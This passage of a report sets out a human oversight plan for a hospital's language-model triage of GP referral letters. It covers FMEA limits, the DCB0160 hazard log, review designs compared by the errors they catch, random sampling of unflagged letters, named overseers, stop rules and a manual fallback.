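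The risk numbers are only a rough guide. A minor nuisance that scores 3 × 9 × 8 comes to 216, the same as a missing page that could make a patient lose their sight. The hospital should therefore deal first with any failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its total. FMEA also takes failures one at a time, so it can overlook combinations, such as a missing page on a day when the experienced nurse is away. MOD's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis*, a British defence procedure, lists FMEA alongside several other methods and advises that no single one suits every system.

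The analysis is slow and depends on who takes part. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had radiotherapy specialists use four language models to suggest failures that experts might overlook. A hospital could try the same, but it should also invite the clerks, who know about everyday problems such as a scanner that jams. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends looking for causes outside the model too, such as a change in the format of data passed between programs or confusion about whom to tell when something looks wrong.

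### DCB0160 and the clinical safety officer

English hospitals have a national standard for this work, DCB0160, which covers organisations that deploy health IT. Its companion, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. DCB0160 requires a hazard log that records each way the system could harm patients, with the causes, the level of risk and the controls. It also requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work.

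Several rows of an FMEA can lead to one entry in the hazard log. In the example, a missing page, a misread word and a wrong sort all create the hazard that an urgent patient waits as if they were routine. DCB0160 rates hazards by severity and likelihood. The hospital should also log the FMEA's detectability scores, because they show where people are least likely to notice a problem unaided.

The current version of the standard, 3.2, was published in 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) still lists it as active. The standard is under review, partly because it doesn't deal adequately with AI, and the consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standard, but that future versions are likely to make compliance a legal duty.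 A hospital building its process now should assume it will have to comply in full.

DCB0160 hasn't ensured that hospitals do the work it requires. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* (2026) examines how GPs get advice from specialists, often through the national electronic referral service. Organisations that used the service could not show that they had met the standard, and nobody had assessed the risks of fitting the service into local pathways. A chain with a language model and a robot has more ways to fail than that service alone.

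### The last moment to undo an error

The robot can move an appointment at any time, but that can't undo any harm the wait has already caused. The last point at which an error can be undone therefore depends on the illness. For the woman with giant cell arteritis, it may be the day her letter arrives, while a patient with a worn knee could wait months without lasting harm. Nobody knows in advance which kind of patient the model has misjudged, so the review has to be quick enough for the most urgent illness likely to be referred by letter.

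NHS England's targets are too slow for this purpose. According to HSSIB, they allow two working days to process an urgent referral and five for a routine one, so an urgent letter that the model sorts as routine joins the slower queue. The hospital in this example reviews letters the same day, and the robot makes no routine bookings until 4 p.m. Until then, a nurse can correct an error before it affects the patient. After that, somebody has to phone the patient, who may already have taken a 20-week wait as a sign that nothing serious is wrong.

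Letters that arrive after 2 p.m. wait until the next working day, which on a Friday means Monday. GPs therefore still need to telephone about emergencies, and the hospital has to tell them so.

Referrals for suspected cancer stay out of this chain. NHS England excludes urgent suspected cancer referrals from its single entry point, but HSSIB found that some services still used the advice route for suspected cancer and that this delayed diagnoses. The hospital should also search the remaining letters for signs of cancer, since a GP may describe them without using the word "cancer".

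The loop starts when the hospital receives the letter and counts its pages. It ends when the patient attends, or when a person has decided what to do about a missed appointment. The main point of intervention is the review before 4 p.m. The GP and patient can catch an error later if the hospital tells them both the urgency category and gives them a number to call if they disagree or the symptoms get worse.

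### How many urgent letters a model might miss

Missing four urgent referrals out of 40 is a miss rate of 10%. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, tested 23 language models on 20 invented letters, and the best agreed with specialists on 18. However, four rheumatologists working independently all agreed on the category for only half the letters, and for eight letters the scoring accepted either of two answers. Some models still rated patients as less urgent than the specialists did. Roberts also cites a study in which people doing the sorting underrated about one in six truly urgent patients.

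With detailed instructions and examples, the cheaper models largely caught up with the expensive ones. The instructions also required the model to make patients wait as long as was safe and to ignore pain. Changing a requirement like that could change who waits, so the hospital should treat an edit to the instructions as seriously as a new model.

Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, tested five models on 100 invented referrals to eye surgeons. They report that the best model recognised 76% of the 71 urgent cases, so it missed 17, but also that it rated only eight of the 100 referrals as less urgent than the surgeons did. These results can't both be right, because every missed urgent case is also a referral rated too low. One of the two sets of results probably has its labels reversed. Depending on which set it is,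 the models missed either 3% to 10% of urgent referrals or 24% to 48%.

There is little evidence from real use. Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, reviewed ten studies published up to February 2024 and found only one model in use at a hospital, where staff used it to correct human errors. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* searched up to November 2025 and found no qualifying real-world safety study of a machine learning or generative system. The hospital must therefore measure its own miss rate, starting with a silent deployment in which clinicians continue to sort every letter.

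### Full review compared with targeted review

The hospital considers two designs. In the first, nurses spend three minutes on each of the 400 letters and notice 60% of the dangerous errors. In the second, they spend six minutes on each of the 60 routine letters that software has flagged, and notice 90% of the errors in them. Both designs assume that nurses correct every error they notice.

| | Review time a day | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
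|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 letters | 20 hours | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 60 flagged letters, containing 3 of the 4 errors | 6 hours | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 60 flagged letters, containing 2 of the 4 errors | 6 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In the error formula, full review has a higher r and targeted review has a higher d. Targeted review catches more errors if the share of all errors that are in flagged letters, multiplied by 0.9, is greater than 0.6. The flagged letters therefore have to contain more than two thirds of the errors. If nurses noticed only 70% of the errors in flagged letters, those letters would have to contain 86% of all errors.

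Nurses could plausibly catch a higher share of the errors in flagged letters, because they have twice as long for each letter and, if the flags work well, one flagged letter in 20 contains an error, compared with one in 100 overall. Mammogram readers also look harder when they know cancer is common on their list. Targeted review also causes fewer unnecessary changes. If nurses wrongly upgrade 2% of the truly routine letters they read, full review would fill about seven urgent slots a day with patients who don't need them, and targeted review would fill about one.

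The flags shouldn't depend only on the model's own confidence, because a model that never saw the second page can be confidently wrong. The software should also flag a letter if:

- the page count doesn't match or the scan is poor
- the GP marked the referral urgent but the model sorted it as routine
- the text mentions a danger sign such as loss of vision
- the model gives different answers when it reads the same letter three times.

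Nurses should read the original scan before they see the model's answer. If they read only the extracted text, they could miss the same page as the model.

The six hours don't include the 40 letters that the model sorts as urgent. Roberts recommends that a clinician review the most urgent categories, which would add two hours at three minutes a letter. That would still save 12 hours compared with full review, and the hospital could use that time to read another 120 randomly chosen unflagged letters. Even if the flags picked up only two of the four errors, the number of errors remaining would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5, slightly fewer than with full review. But if nurses noticed only 60% of errors in those extra letters, 1.7 would remain.

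### Why somebody must read letters that nobody flagged

Nurses who read only flagged letters can't tell whether the flags pick up three out of every four errors or only two. If it were two, the nurses would find fewer errors, and the model could appear to have improved. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend checking whether a system passes the right cases to people and whether reviewers find errors in time to correct them. To check the first, someone has to read a random sample of the 300 routine letters that the software didn't flag.

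The silent deployment gives a first estimate of the share of dangerous errors that the flags catch. In 25 working days the model would sort 10,000 letters and make about 100 dangerous errors. If the flags caught 75 of them, the true share would probably lie between 66% and 84%, which just includes the two-thirds break-even point. Doubling the trial would narrow the range to 69% to 81%. These figures are slightly optimistic, because clinicians will miss some urgent letters themselves.

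Sampling has to continue after launch because letters and software change. Reading 20 unflagged letters a day takes two hours. At that rate, reviewers should find an error about every 17 working days if one a day goes unflagged, or about every eight if two do. Telling these two error rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about seven months. Reading 100 letters a day at first would shorten that to six weeks, and the total of 18 hours a day would still be less than full review.

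Even if 300 sampled letters contained no errors, the true error rate could still be 1% by the rule of three, which would mean three dangerous errors among the unflagged letters every day.

The software should mix the sampled letters with the flagged ones without labelling which are which, so that nurses read both with the same care. To measure the detection rate, the safety officer should also plant a few invented test letters each week and remove them before the robot books appointments from them.

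### Who watches which part

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing individual outputs in real time, monitoring the system over weeks, and checking compliance with rules. They also provide a template for recording who does what. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The hospital therefore makes one named person responsible for each decision, with a deputy.

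| Overseer | Competence | Time | Authority | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurses (two) | Experience in outpatient care, training on the model's known errors, a pass on the test letters | 4 hours a day each | Hold any booking, upgrade any referral | A third trained nurse |
| Specialist | Consultant in the relevant field | 2.5 hours a day across all specialties | Decide disputed cases, approve any downgrade | Another consultant on the rota |
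| Booking manager | Knows the booking system and the robot | 45 minutes a day for the count and missing bookings | Stop the robot and the letters | Senior booking clerk |
| Clinical safety officer | Registered clinician with risk management training | One day a week, and on call by phone | Switch off the model across the hospital | Second trained safety officer |
| Governance committee | Clinical, IT and booking leads, a GP and a patient | Monthly meeting | Approve launch, changes and restart | Vice-chair between meetings |

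A nurse can make a referral more urgent alone but needs the specialist's agreement to make it less urgent, because a wrong downgrade is the more dangerous mistake. The nurses have eight hours for 80 letters, and the hospital shouldn't reward them for finishing early. HSSIB asks hospitals whether specialists have protected time for reviewing requests from GPs. Without it, specialists would have to take the 2.5 hours from their clinics or evenings.

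The safety officer can stop the model without the committee's permission, because a committee that meets monthly could take four weeks to act on a fault that affects 400 people a day.

### When to stop, and how to work without the model

The number of letters sorted as urgent each day gives the quickest warning. If the average is 40, the daily count will usually fall between about 28 and 52 by chance. A count below 20 would be a strong sign of a fault, such as a scanner that drops pages. The sample gives a slower warning. If one error a day normally escapes the flags, there is about a 3% chance of finding four or more errors in the sample over 20 working days. If the flags stopped working and all four errors a day escaped, that chance would rise to about 70%.

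If the hospital stops the model, full review of the letters will take 20 hours a day, but nurses and specialists now have only about ten hours for this work. On the first day, the nurses could spend one minute on each letter and look only for danger signs, which would take six hours and 40 minutes. Other clinicians would then have to help sort the rest within five working days. The hospital therefore needs to agree in advance which clinics or meetings it would cancel, and practise the switch to manual review twice a year.

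If the record system fails as well, clerks need a recent printed list of free appointments. Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* reports that HSSIB plans to investigate how hospitals manage such failures.

### The oversight plan

The following plan fits on one page. The hospital would add names, phone numbers and a date for the next review.

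| Part | What the hospital has agreed |
|---|---|
| Scope | All outpatient referral letters except suspected cancer, from arrival at the hospital until the patient attends or a person decides what to do about a missed appointment. |
| Roles | Triage nurses review letters. The specialist settles disputes and checks every letter sorted as urgent. The booking manager checks the daily count. The clinical safety officer keeps the hazard log and monitors the model. The committee approves changes. Each has a named deputy. |
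| Review rule | Nurses read 60 flagged and 20 randomly chosen unflagged letters each day, from the original scan, before 4 p.m. For the first six weeks, other trained staff raise the random sample to 100. The robot books no routine appointment until the nurses have finished. If they run late, it waits. |
| Stop rule | The safety officer switches off the model if it sorts fewer than 20 letters as urgent on a normal working day, if the random sample reveals four missed urgent letters in 20 working days, or if an error seriously harms a patient. The booking manager stops the robot and the letters if nobody can explain a gap in the daily count by noon the next day. Only the committee, or its vice-chair between meetings, can approve a restart. |
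| Manual fallback | Nurses check every new letter for danger signs the same day. Clinicians sort the rest within five working days, and clerks book by hand. The safety officer lists every patient whom the model sorted since the last known good day, and nurses recheck those sorted as routine, starting with the most recent. |
| Changes that trigger reassessment | A new model or version, any edit to its instructions, a new scanner or text extraction program, a change to the flags, the booking system or the letter template, a new specialty or source of referrals, or a cut in reviewers' hours. The safety officer updates the FMEA and hazard log, and the changed system runs silently before it sorts live referrals. |
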